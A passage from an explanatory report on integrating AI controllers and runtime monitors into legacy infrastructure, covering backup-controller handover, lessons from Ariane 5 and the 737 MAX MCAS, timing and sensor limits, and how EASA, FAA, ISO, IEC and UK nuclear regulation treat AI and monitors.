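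Restricting where the cars drive requires much less new evidence. Waymo's freeway pause removed the hazard without changing how the cars drive on city streets, so most of the evidence from those streets still applied. The company had responded similarly after a robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA, by April 20, 2026 Waymo had tightened the fleet's weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix.

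## Adding AI and its monitors to existing infrastructure

Waymo can update its whole driverless fleet in 13 days. The owner of a power station, railway or chemical plant usually can't update equipment that quickly, because it has to keep running and its maker may not permit changes. AI added to these facilities has to work with legacy systems, meaning equipment or software whose designers didn't plan for AI.

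### What older equipment assumes

Many plants run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small industrial computers. Many times a second, a PLC reads its sensors, runs its program, and sets its valves and motors. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026) describes commercial PLCs as closed combinations of hardware and software, built to behave predictably, that perform a largely fixed task once in service. Manufacturers often forbid plant operators to modify them. *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (2025) attributes this to liability, the work involved and the risk of interrupting production.

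| Assumption | How AI can break it | How a monitor can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response time | A network's running time can vary with the processor's other work | It adds a delay of its own and may compete for the same processor |
| Known failure modes | A network can give a plausible wrong command while all the hardware works | False alarms and badly timed handovers are new failures |
| Rare changes | Developers expect to retrain the network | Its coverage needs measuring again after each retraining |
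| Service life of decades | Chips and software libraries may go out of support within years | Its thresholds become outdated as the plant wears |

So far, engineers have used AI in industrial control mainly to help them choose equipment and write programs, which leaves these assumptions intact. Difficulties begin when the AI's output directly controls equipment, such as a valve.

Winther and Fredriksen describe two ways to add AI to an existing control system, both of which keep the old control program as a backup. On every control cycle, a monitor selects either the AI or the old program to run the next cycle. The monitor checks the state of the plant, such as its temperature or pressure, instead of the AI's commands. This gives the AI the most freedom, because the monitor intervenes at the last possible moment.

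### A plant with a separate safety system

In the first design, an independent safety function already protects the plant. A chemical reactor, for instance, may have a shutdown system with its own sensors and valves. The only new claim engineers then have to establish is that the AI and the monitor do not affect the safety function. If the AI misbehaves, the shutdown system stops the plant. Winther and Fredriksen treat these shutdowns as a reliability problem and use the monitor and the old program to keep them rare.

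Engineers can check much of the claim by looking for anything the AI and the shutdown system share, such as a sensor, a power supply or a network. A shared valve matters even if the shutdown system can always override the AI, because an AI that adjusts the valve thousands of times a day may wear it out.

The claim is harder to defend if the AI triggers the shutdown system more often, because

accidents per year = demands per year × probability that the shutdown system fails on demand

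If the old program needed the shutdown system once in ten years, and the system fails once in 1,000 demands, the plant would have one accident in 10,000 years. An AI that needs it four times a year raises this to one accident in 250 years, even though the shutdown system is no less reliable. Above a certain number, extra shutdowns are therefore a safety problem as well as a reliability problem, and the safety case has to state that number.

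This gives the monitor a safety task after all, but a fairly easy one. To reduce demands from four a year to one in ten years, the monitor and the old program together have to prevent 39 out of 40. Engineers could support that claim by testing them on about 120 realistic cases in a row without a failure. Supporting it from the plant's own operating record would take 30 years without a shutdown.

The AI may also trigger the shutdown system in ways the old program did not. For example, a vessel might withstand 25 bar and have a shutdown that starts at 20 bar and takes two seconds. The old program opened one valve at a time, so the pressure never rose faster than 2 bar per second and peaked at 24 bar. If the AI opens two valves together and the pressure rises at 4 bar per second, it reaches 28 bar, and the vessel may burst even though the shutdown system worked as designed. A simple fixed limit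 on how fast the AI can change its commands would prevent this, but someone has to know that the old design relied on slow changes.

Winther and Fredriksen see no serious problem in showing that the safety function is unaffected. That is reasonable for the wiring, but engineers also have to compare the demands the AI creates with those the safety function was built to handle.

### A plant whose old controller kept it safe

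In the second design, there is no separate safety function, because the old control program kept the plant safe as part of its normal work. The monitor and the old program now have to do this together, and engineers must establish three claims:

1. The monitor detects when the plant leaves defined bounds and hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe.
2. The old program can keep the plant safe from the moment it takes over.
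3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old program to fail at this.

The first claim depends on the speed of the process, which Winther and Fredriksen name as the key question. If a tank overflows at 100% and the monitor hands over at 85%, the sensor, monitor and valve together have 15 minutes to respond when the level rises one percentage point a minute, but only 15 seconds when it rises one point a second. Winther and Fredriksen consider this design viable in many situations but prefer the first design.

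The old program's years of running the plant do not fully support the second claim, because it mostly handled conditions that resulted from its own control. Now it takes over only when something is going wrong, perhaps in a state that would never have developed under its control.

The old program may also have built up a large error total while the AI was in control. Many controllers add up past errors and use the total to correct their output. Suppose the old program is set to hold the tank at 50%, while the AI holds it at 55% for efficiency. The old program still calculates commands that nobody uses, and every second it adds 0.01 percentage points of valve travel to its total for each point of error. After an hour, the total is 180 points, although the valve's whole range is 100. When the program takes over, it may keep the inlet shut long after the level has fallen below 50%, and the tank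 could run dry. Many controllers limit the total to prevent this, but an engineer may have to test a 30-year-old program to find out whether it does.

The usual remedy is to make the old program's total follow the AI's commands while the AI is in control. This requires modifying the trusted program and feeding it the AI's output, which makes the third claim harder to establish. Winther and Fredriksen call this claim a familiar kind of problem, but not a trivial one. For the first two claims, they point to existing mathematical methods, but these require a model of how the plant behaves, and there may not be an accurate one for an old plant.

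### Ariane 5

Two disasters involving conventional software rather than AI show how such claims can fail. In the first, on June 4, 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. Its guidance unit, which measures the rocket's angles and speeds, was practically the same as the one that had worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 used it under new conditions.

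The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the failure to a routine that aligns the inertial reference unit before launch. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but its developers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

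Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. A value related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the largest number its 16-bit format can hold. The software detected the error and, as specified, shut the unit down. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then used the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

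The developers had known that seven values might cause such an error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the three either could not grow too large or had a wide margin, but nobody appears to have checked this against the new rocket's flight path, which the project's partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. The partners also replaced the real units with software models in the full flight simulations, partly because they considered the units already qualified. Testing the real unit with the new flight path would have revealed the fault.

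An old controller that serves as the backup for an AI is in a similar position, because its good record comes from the old plant's conditions and the AI may create different ones. The Ariane 501 inquiry board's recommendations would suit an AI upgrade. They include stating every restriction on a component's use, putting the new operating conditions in its specification, and testing the complete system with as much real equipment as possible. The European Space Agency announced in *Ariane 501* (1996) that the programme would act on all the board's recommendations.

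### MCAS

In the second case, Boeing added an automatic function to an old design. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* explains that Boeing extended an existing trim system with a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a fault in one was enough to activate MCAS.

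Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. Boeing kept this rating when it extended MCAS to lower speeds. The pilots were in effect the backup controller, so Winther and Fredriksen's three claims apply to them.

The first claim requires timely detection. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the tail but left out the sensor fault that might cause the movement. In the accidents, the false sensor reading also set off a stall warning and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Three crews faced this combination, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

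The second claim is that the backup can cope. One of the three crews eventually did, by switching off the electric trim and adjusting the tail by hand, and landed. On the same aircraft's next flight, on October 29, 2018, the automatic trim pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and all 189 people on board died. The third crew's aircraft crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157.

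MCAS also undermined the backup, contrary to the third claim. It could activate again five seconds after the pilots corrected it, and each activation moved the tail by another fixed amount. The FAA (2020) concluded that repeated activations could tilt the tail so far that the crew could not counter it with the control column alone.

Boeing's later changes address the same three points. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and stops while the pilots still have enough control. Another monitor can shut down faulty trim commands from the flight computers. The FAA also required that safe flight after a failure of this system no longer depend on how quickly the crew carry out a procedure. These measures are fairly simple, and the second sensor had been on the aircraft from the start.

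### Timing

A correct command is useless if it arrives too late. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran a small image classifier on a compact computer while other programs competed for its resources. The experiment assumed a device that needs an answer every 100 milliseconds. These are the times on the computer's ordinary processor:

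| Other work | Average time | 99% of answers arrived within |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| Processor 25% busy | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| Processor 75% busy | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| Processor, memory, disk and radio all in use | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

At 25% load, the average response time was comfortably within the deadline, but at least one answer in 100 was late. An accuracy test would have missed these delays because the classifier's outputs never changed. On the same computer's graphics chip (GPU), the average stayed below 11 milliseconds under all these loads. The two versions used different software and numerical precision, so the chip alone may not explain the difference in speed. Moving a network to a different chip also changes its rounding, which can invalidate a proof about the network.

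GPUs also have timing problems. *DARIS* (2025) explains that GPUs' parallel processing makes running times hard to predict, and that running one network at a time restores predictability but gets less work done. Running networks one at a time also makes redundancy harder. According to *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026), an international technical report on AI and functional safety proposes running several diverse networks and taking a vote. Three networks that take 30 milliseconds each, run one after another, would use 90 of the 100 milliseconds and leave 10 for the vote, the monitor and everything else.

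In most systems, an ordinary processor running Linux also has to start each step of the GPU's work, which makes its timing vary more. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) keep the whole loop on the GPU. In their test, which sent camera images to a display, this cut the variation in delay from 4.83 to 0.66 milliseconds. They work for Nvidia, which makes the chips, and their measurements do not prove an upper limit on the delay. They also report that most real-time operating systems, which are designed for strict deadlines, cannot run GPU software. The one commercial exception they name supports only a safety-certified part of Nvidia's software.

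Timing is easier to test than rare accidents. If a system gives ten answers a second and none is late during about 83 hours under the heaviest load it will meet, the test shows with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million answers is late. At one in a million, an answer would still be late about every 28 hours, so the plant has to tolerate some delays. A conventional timer can hand control to the old program whenever an answer is overdue, but the old program must be able to take over safely.

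### Sensors and test copies

Engineers chose an existing plant's sensors for the old controller, and a monitor that switches control from the AI to a backup may need better ones. For example, a reactor might become dangerous at 200°C and be able to heat up by half a degree per second. If the backup needs 20 seconds to stop the rise, the temperature can climb another 10 degrees after the handover. If the thermometer updates only every 10 seconds, the latest reading may also be 5 degrees too low. The monitor therefore has to hand over when the reading reaches 185°C. In a plant that normally runs between 180 and 190°C, it would repeatedly take control away from the AI during normal operation. A faster thermometer would help, but the plant may have to wait until its next shutdown to install one.

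Old data can limit an AI system as much as old sensors can. *UQ-ACE* (2026) notes that plants often keep long operating records, which developers can use for training. But an archive that stores one average per minute will hide a two-second disturbance, and a well-run plant has few records of dangerous situations.

Collecting new data about such situations is difficult too. *UQ-ACE* explains that engineers often can't experiment on a large plant, because interruptions are expensive and the experiment may put the plant in an unsafe state. Few owners have a second plant to test on. A two-week maintenance shutdown allows at most 336 hours of testing, and even if the AI ran without failure throughout, this would support only the claim that it fails no more than about once every 112 hours.

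Engineers can instead run the AI in parallel with the old controller and record its commands without carrying them out. This is safe and reveals many mistakes. But it doesn't show how the plant would have responded to those commands, so engineers can't tell what states the AI would have led to or whether the old controller could have recovered from them. They need a simulation to find out, and someone has to check that it still matches a plant altered by decades of repairs.

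### Bought models and new connections

According to techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, most British infrastructure operators buy AI instead of building it. An operator may therefore have no access to the training data, the network's weights or the supplier's test results. Some equipment now comes with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from nine government agencies in seven countries. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment. The guidance advises operators to use contracts to require suppliers to disclose what AI a product contains and where its model runs, and to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. Operators should also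 control when AI features are switched on or off. A large utility may be able to insist on these terms, but a small water company probably has less bargaining power.

New connections also add security risks, because an attacker who can reach the AI may be able to reach any controllers it is connected to. CISA therefore prefers designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI lasting access to it. This works for an AI that predicts when a pump will need repair. But an AI that controls equipment, such as one that adjusts the pump directly, has to run inside the plant's network or have access to it from outside, and so does its monitor.

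Old and new protective systems may also interfere with each other. Uber resolved such a conflict by disabling its car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking system, and that system would probably have prevented a death. The owner of an old plant has at least as much reason as Uber had to keep a working protection switched on.

### How far prototypes meet the requirements

CISA also asks operators to first consider whether established technology would do the job. It recommends that they test AI away from the running plant, set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, update their existing safety procedures to cover the new ways the system can fail, and make sure staff keep the skills to run the plant by hand. CISA states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

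The guidance also advises operators to limit an AI's active control unless a person is involved. But it warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, so in a fast process the person may not be able to help. It gives no general figures for acceptable delays, false alarms or missed dangers, so these have to come from each plant's hazard analysis.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 226 sources on the security of advanced AI in infrastructure and concludes that research often assumes conditions that operators do not have. Researchers tend to work with models they can inspect, experiments they can repeat and systems with clear boundaries, while operators have equipment that must keep running, short test windows, old and new data formats, closed products and little tolerance for false alarms.

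Thapa and colleagues derive five criteria from these constraints. A safeguard should contain a problem quickly, give explanations that operators can act on, withstand attack, cover the supply chain, and fit into incident response. For the first criterion, they count the whole time from the start of a problem to its containment. A detector might raise the alarm in two seconds, but operators might then need two minutes to confirm it, three to agree on a response and three to carry it out. The total is just over eight minutes, and a detector ten times faster would shorten it by less than two seconds. In the acetone plant experiment, one of the pump failures stopped the plant sooner than that, in about seven minutes.

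The prototypes meet some of these requirements, but under easier conditions. The simulated acetone plant, for example, paused while the language models worked. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) presents an assistant that writes PLC programs and has well-designed limits on its authority. It has four levels of access, from advice only to installing a program, and an engineer has to confirm the installation. Its developers demonstrated it on a small machine that sorts coloured metal discs, where a bad program would do little harm. The design by Sinha and colleagues addresses timing but not whether the output is safe.

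Thapa and colleagues find that many tools for tracing components, monitoring and incident response are still prototypes or come from ordinary office computing. Military Embedded Systems' *Lynx offers LYNX MOSA.ic.AI deployment platform for mission-critical environments* (2026) reports Lynx's claim that many AI projects stall between prototype and use because they lack bounded timing and evidence for certification. Lynx sells a product for this problem, but its diagnosis agrees with the survey's findings.

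Research is thinnest on how failures spread from one system to another. Thapa and colleagues found that 23 of the 226 sources dealt with this, compared with 157 on new abilities to attack and defend. If several utilities use the same supplier's model, one fault could affect them all at once, just as one fault disabled Ariane 5's identical guidance units. techUK's priorities for the British government therefore include mapping where infrastructure operators use AI and who is responsible for it.

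## Simpler safeguards, and what regulators accept

The owner of an old plant can avoid many of these difficulties by giving the AI a job where its mistakes do little harm. Winther and Fredriksen recommend looking for such designs before trying to make the AI trustworthy. Engineers can build the safety function without AI, keep people away from the machine, restrict the conditions in which it runs, or have the AI advise a person who makes the decisions. Each option simplifies the safety argument but gives up some of what the AI could do.

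### Safety functions without AI

Railway signals protect trains without recognising anything. In a common design, a weak current runs through the rails of each section of track. A train's axles connect the two rails and divert the current, which turns the signal behind the train to "stop". A broken wire also cuts off the current, so this fault stops traffic rather than leaving a train undetected. Winther and Fredriksen cite railway signalling and the trip systems that shut down nuclear reactors as examples of safety layers that often need only basic conventional technology.

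If a train's brakes always respond to the signals, an AI can drive it without endangering the train ahead. Engineers can also claim the stronger bound that a simple second channel allows. But dividing the line into sections limits how many trains it can carry. If sections are 2 km long, a train at 100 km/h takes 72 seconds to cross one, and the next train must wait outside it for that long, even if it could safely follow more closely. The signals also don't detect a fallen tree or a person on the line, because neither connects the rails electrically. A driverless train on an unfenced line would have to recognise such obstacles, which usually requires learned perception.

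Cars face a much wider range of hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, which seems to count against protecting a car with a few simple rules. But they also give the opposing argument that the exact circumstances hardly matter at the last second, because the only responses left are braking and swerving. A set of simple guards might then be enough, provided engineers can show that it always picks the right response.

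Regulators already rely on such guards to protect human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a US rule will require automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. However, emergency braking can't deal with hazards that involve no collision. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews.

### Keeping people and machines apart

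Engineers can sometimes change the task so that a simple safeguard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a planned self-driving shuttle could run on an isolated track instead of sharing a road, and would then need no sophisticated perception. Many airports already have driverless trains of this kind.

In a factory, a light barrier can stop a robot arm when somebody walks towards it. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the arm takes half a second to stop, the barrier must be at least 0.8 metres from the area the arm can reach, plus an allowance for the person's reach. Nobody has to predict what the AI will do inside that area. But if a new version of the AI moves the arm faster and stopping takes a full second, the 0.8 metres becomes 1.6. A fixed speed limit in the arm's conventional motor controls would prevent this.

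Separation takes space and money, and work stops whenever a person comes close. A vehicle on a track can also reach only the places along it. Separation cannot work for machines that must operate among people, such as delivery robots and city taxis.

### Narrower operating conditions

Restricting where and when a system runs can remove most of the danger with little loss of service. Suppose a car's AI fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours in fog and once in 10 million hours otherwise. If 1% of its hours are foggy, its average rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, with about 90% of the failures occurring in fog. Keeping the car off the road in fog would lower the rate to 10⁻⁷ per hour and reduce its operating hours by only 1%. If the fog detector misses one foggy hour in ten, however, the rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, because the few missed hours add about as many dangerous failures as all the clear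 hours combined.

The National Academies committee warns about this dependence on detection, using the example of a system that is allowed to drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. Satellite positioning can establish where the car is, but checking for fog or rain may require computer vision, which also makes errors. Unfamiliar objects will also appear within the permitted conditions, such as a new kind of vehicle on a clear day.

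Bloomfield and Rushby list "micro-ODDs" among the ways to rely less on learned perception. ODD stands for operational design domain, the standards' term for operating conditions, and a micro-ODD is a subset of those conditions with its own assumptions and safeguards. In the earlier braking example, a car that had to allow for slippery roads everywhere would have to assume it needs 35 metres to stop from 50 km/h. With a separate micro-ODD for dry roads, it could assume 21 metres there and drive more normally. The danger then moves to the boundaries between micro-ODDs, because a car that mistakes an icy bridge for a dry road will brake too late.

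Dividing the conditions also increases the evidence engineers need. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light, five types of road and four densities of traffic make 240 combinations. Showing an average failure rate below one in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 failure-free hours, but showing the same rate separately for each combination takes about 720,000. Engineers can reduce the hours needed by arguing that evidence from one combination applies to others, but they have to justify that argument.

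### AI that only advises

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that AI should support human operators, who must remain the sole decision-makers. AVweb describes a system that fits this role. FOR-DEC AI helps crews organise information and compare options, and its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot still decides.

Advice is safe only if people can recognise when it is bad. Suppose a crew working alone makes the wrong decision once in 1,000 times. Good advice from an AI would prevent half of those mistakes, but the crew follow 30% of its bad advice. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 times, the crew's error rate falls to about 0.8 in 1,000. If the AI is wrong once in 100 times, the rate rises to about 3.5 in 1,000, and the crew would do better without the AI.

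In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that users may trust an AI too much or too little, and that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs training, clear alerts and a workable way to override the system. Considering advice also takes time. A crew may have several minutes to choose a diversion airport, but a driver can't consider a recommendation about a pedestrian who is two seconds away.

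### What restraint costs

The first argument against simple safeguards is that they act late. With the half-second delay assumed earlier, a car travelling at 110 km/h needs about 82 metres for an emergency stop at 7 m/s² and about 250 metres for a comfortable stop at 2 m/s². A guard that brakes gently therefore has to recognise a hazard about three times as far away, where a simple radar rule may confuse a stationary lorry with a sign above the road. Better perception would let the guard act earlier and give drivers behind more time to respond.

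Simple rules also limit what a capable AI can achieve. Winther and Fredriksen point out that a monitor checking the AI's output will discard any output that fails its checks, even if it is smarter than a conventional algorithm's. They also accept that AI may be the only realistic option for some tasks, including autonomous driving. They write that "we are stuck" if the AI then has to perform the safety function and nobody can assure it.

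The strict approach can also leave people exposed to human error. Suppose a shuttle on its own track prevents 99% of the injuries on the journeys it replaces but can replace only 2% of car journeys. If injuries are spread evenly over all car journeys, the shuttle prevents about 2% of all injuries. A robotaxi that prevents 80% of the injuries on the journeys it replaces, and can replace half of all car journeys, prevents 40%. Waymo's record makes the 80% figure plausible on the streets where its cars drive. EASA also acknowledges that some AI applications bring safety improvements that conventional methods could not.

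This argument is strong if the goal is to injure fewer people than human drivers do. It doesn't establish a failure rate near 10⁻⁹ per hour, and it is weaker in aviation, where the existing system causes very few deaths.

*CUBICS* offers a more optimistic view of assuring learned perception itself, treating each kind of driving situation separately. If a network often misses pedestrians on wet nights but rarely in daylight, the car might need to slow down only on wet nights.

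*CUBICS* draws on work by Burton and colleagues, who express safety claims in Subjective Logic, a form of probability that keeps a separate figure for missing evidence. In its standard version, after r favourable and s unfavourable observations,

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Suppose a network has made no errors in 998 tests in daylight and none in 8 tests in snow. Its measured error rate is zero in both, but the uncertainty is 0.2% in daylight and 20% in snow. Engineers can collect more data in snow, or keep the car off snowy roads until they have it.

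This approach could support moderate targets. It doesn't make very low rates easier to establish, since reducing the uncertainty to one in a billion would take about 2 billion observations. The car also has to reliably identify which situation it is in.

### Aviation rules in Europe

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. They would adapt the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. The agency's progress varies with how much authority the AI has.

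| Level | What the AI does | Where EASA covers it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information with no link to decisions | Not in the 2025 proposal |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information or decide | 2025 proposal |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | 2025 proposal |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | 2026 concept paper |

The proposal excludes systems that could fail catastrophically and systems that keep learning in service, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*. For other systems, applicants rate the severity of each hazard from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no effect), estimate its likelihood, and work out how much assurance the AI needs. 120magl gives automated taxiing an illustrative rating of H3. The proposal would probably exclude the hypothetical runway system that Paul and colleagues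 studied, which needs the most demanding level of rigour.

EASA told Halldale that it was limiting how critical an AI system may be at first. Developers would have to retrain their models offline, introduce each new version through a controlled process, and monitor performance in service.

Public comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released technical guidance in June, the proposed third issue of its concept paper, which covers Level 3, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI. The consultation on it ended on August 12.

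Approval of the higher levels may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 before 2035. He gave 2050 as the date for Level 3 systems that people cannot override.

EASA handles applications through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the ordinary rules don't cover. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is an EASA special condition for small aeroplanes. According to EASA's AI roadmap, the agency already applies its concept papers to certification projects through such conditions.

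Developers can claim credit for a monitor under this approach. The second issue of EASA's concept paper includes "safety risk mitigation", an extra layer for the risk that remains when developers cannot fully explain or assure the learned component. One example is a monitor that hands control to a conventional backup. The monitor supplements the evidence about the AI but does not replace it. Developers must also assure the monitor itself, on the strict terms Fenn and colleagues described.

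*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. A developer who uses an out-of-distribution detector, for example, has to justify the choice of detector and its error rates for the particular aircraft, rather than simply installing an approved one.

EASA's 2026 paper treats verifiers and other tools much as DO-178C does. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. According to 120magl, the 2025 proposal excludes AI verification tools unless people independently check them. If the final rule requires a human check, an AI that writes proofs might not qualify even when a small, trusted program checks every step.

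### The US position in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is still developing its guidance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the FAA and EASA as adapting established certification principles to AI instead of replacing them. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours introducing AI in small steps and treats models that stay fixed after training separately from those that keep learning.

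The US and Europe may end up with similar technical rules, because industry is writing a joint standard. The standard will provide guidelines for developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning, according to its title in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. The committee writing it was formed in 2019 and had published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy by the time of the presentation.

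Until AI-specific rules exist, a US applicant gets credit for a monitor mainly through the ordinary rules on system architecture. The applicant has to show that the monitor detects the relevant failures, that the backup can handle them and that one fault cannot disable both the AI and its protection. ASTM's standard on runtime assurance gives a procedure for this. The existing rules for tool qualification apply to a verifier, but the specification gap remains.

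### Road vehicles

The main specification for AI in cars is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It has no legal force of its own, and as a "publicly available specification" it ranks below a full international standard. It extends ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera network that misses a pedestrian in low sun.

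ISO/PAS 8800 allows AI in safety-related functions if developers can justify it in an assurance argument. They derive requirements for the AI from the hazards of the whole vehicle, show that the data are suitable, test the trained system and plan how to monitor it in service. The specification doesn't set a single safe error rate for all cars, so developers have to propose and defend a target.

A monitor can reduce what developers must prove about the AI. ISO 26262 lets engineers split a requirement at level D, the strictest, between two components. One permitted split assigns level D to the monitor and only ordinary quality management to the AI. The two components must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to satisfy the original requirement alone. An emergency brake that does not address sideways collisions therefore cannot serve as the monitor for a requirement to avoid collisions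 in general.

Under ISO 26262, the need to qualify a verifier depends on whether its errors could introduce or hide a fault, and on how likely the team is to notice those errors. A tool needs no qualification if the team would almost certainly catch its mistakes. This favours verifiers that produce proofs a separate program can check.

### Industrial plants

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, and many industries have their own versions of it. It allows an ordinary control system to remain outside its requirements, but engineers may then claim a dangerous failure rate no lower than one in 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. The same limit would apply to an AI controller left outside the requirements, even if it failed far less often.

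A separate safety function can supply the rest of the risk reduction. Suppose the plant's limit is 10⁻⁸ accidents per hour and the AI is credited with 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. The safety function can then fail on at most one demand in 1,000. A function that fails less often than this falls into the third of the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers must show that it is independent of the AI, that its hardware is reliable enough and that they developed its software with the rigour its level requires. A conventional monitor can meet these conditions, but a neural network performing the safety function would have to meet them too.

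*Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts uses of AI by their connection with the safety function.

- At level A, the AI is part of the safety function.
- At level B, engineers use it only to develop a safety-related system.
- At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by triggering more shutdowns.
- At level D, separation keeps it from affecting the safety function at all.

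TR 5469 also groups AI technologies by whether existing standards can deal with them. An AI at level D is the easiest case, because the evidence is then mostly about the separation. The hardest is an AI at level A that uses a technology for which nobody has identified adequate methods. The AI controller in the previous section, which caused four demands a year on the shutdown system, would be at level C, because the extra demands raise the accident rate even if its wiring is separate. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements that a product could be certified against.

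European requirements also depend on the AI's role. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) gives two main conditions for AI in a regulated product to count as high-risk: the AI is a safety component or is itself the product, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The AI Act's definition of a safety component, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes any component that fulfils a safety function or whose malfunction endangers people or property. A learned monitor can therefore bring a product under the high-risk requirements. Keeping AI out of the safety function may avoid them, but only if the AI's malfunctions don't endanger people or property.

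### Nuclear power

In Britain, each nuclear operator has to make a safety case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation judges whether it is good enough. The regulator does not work from a list of permitted technologies. It has published Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which reviews AI technologies and existing regulation.

For a computer-based safety system, the regulator expects two kinds of evidence. The first shows that the developers followed excellent practice at every stage, from specification to testing. The second comes from checks by people independent of the developers, often including many tests that imitate real demands. A simple conventional monitor can be supported by both kinds and so earn credit for reducing risk. A neural network can go through the independent tests, but its developers can provide much less evidence of the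 first kind because they have no complete specification to start from. A verifier's proof could contribute to the independent checks if the operator can justify trusting the verifier and show what the proved property means for the reactor.
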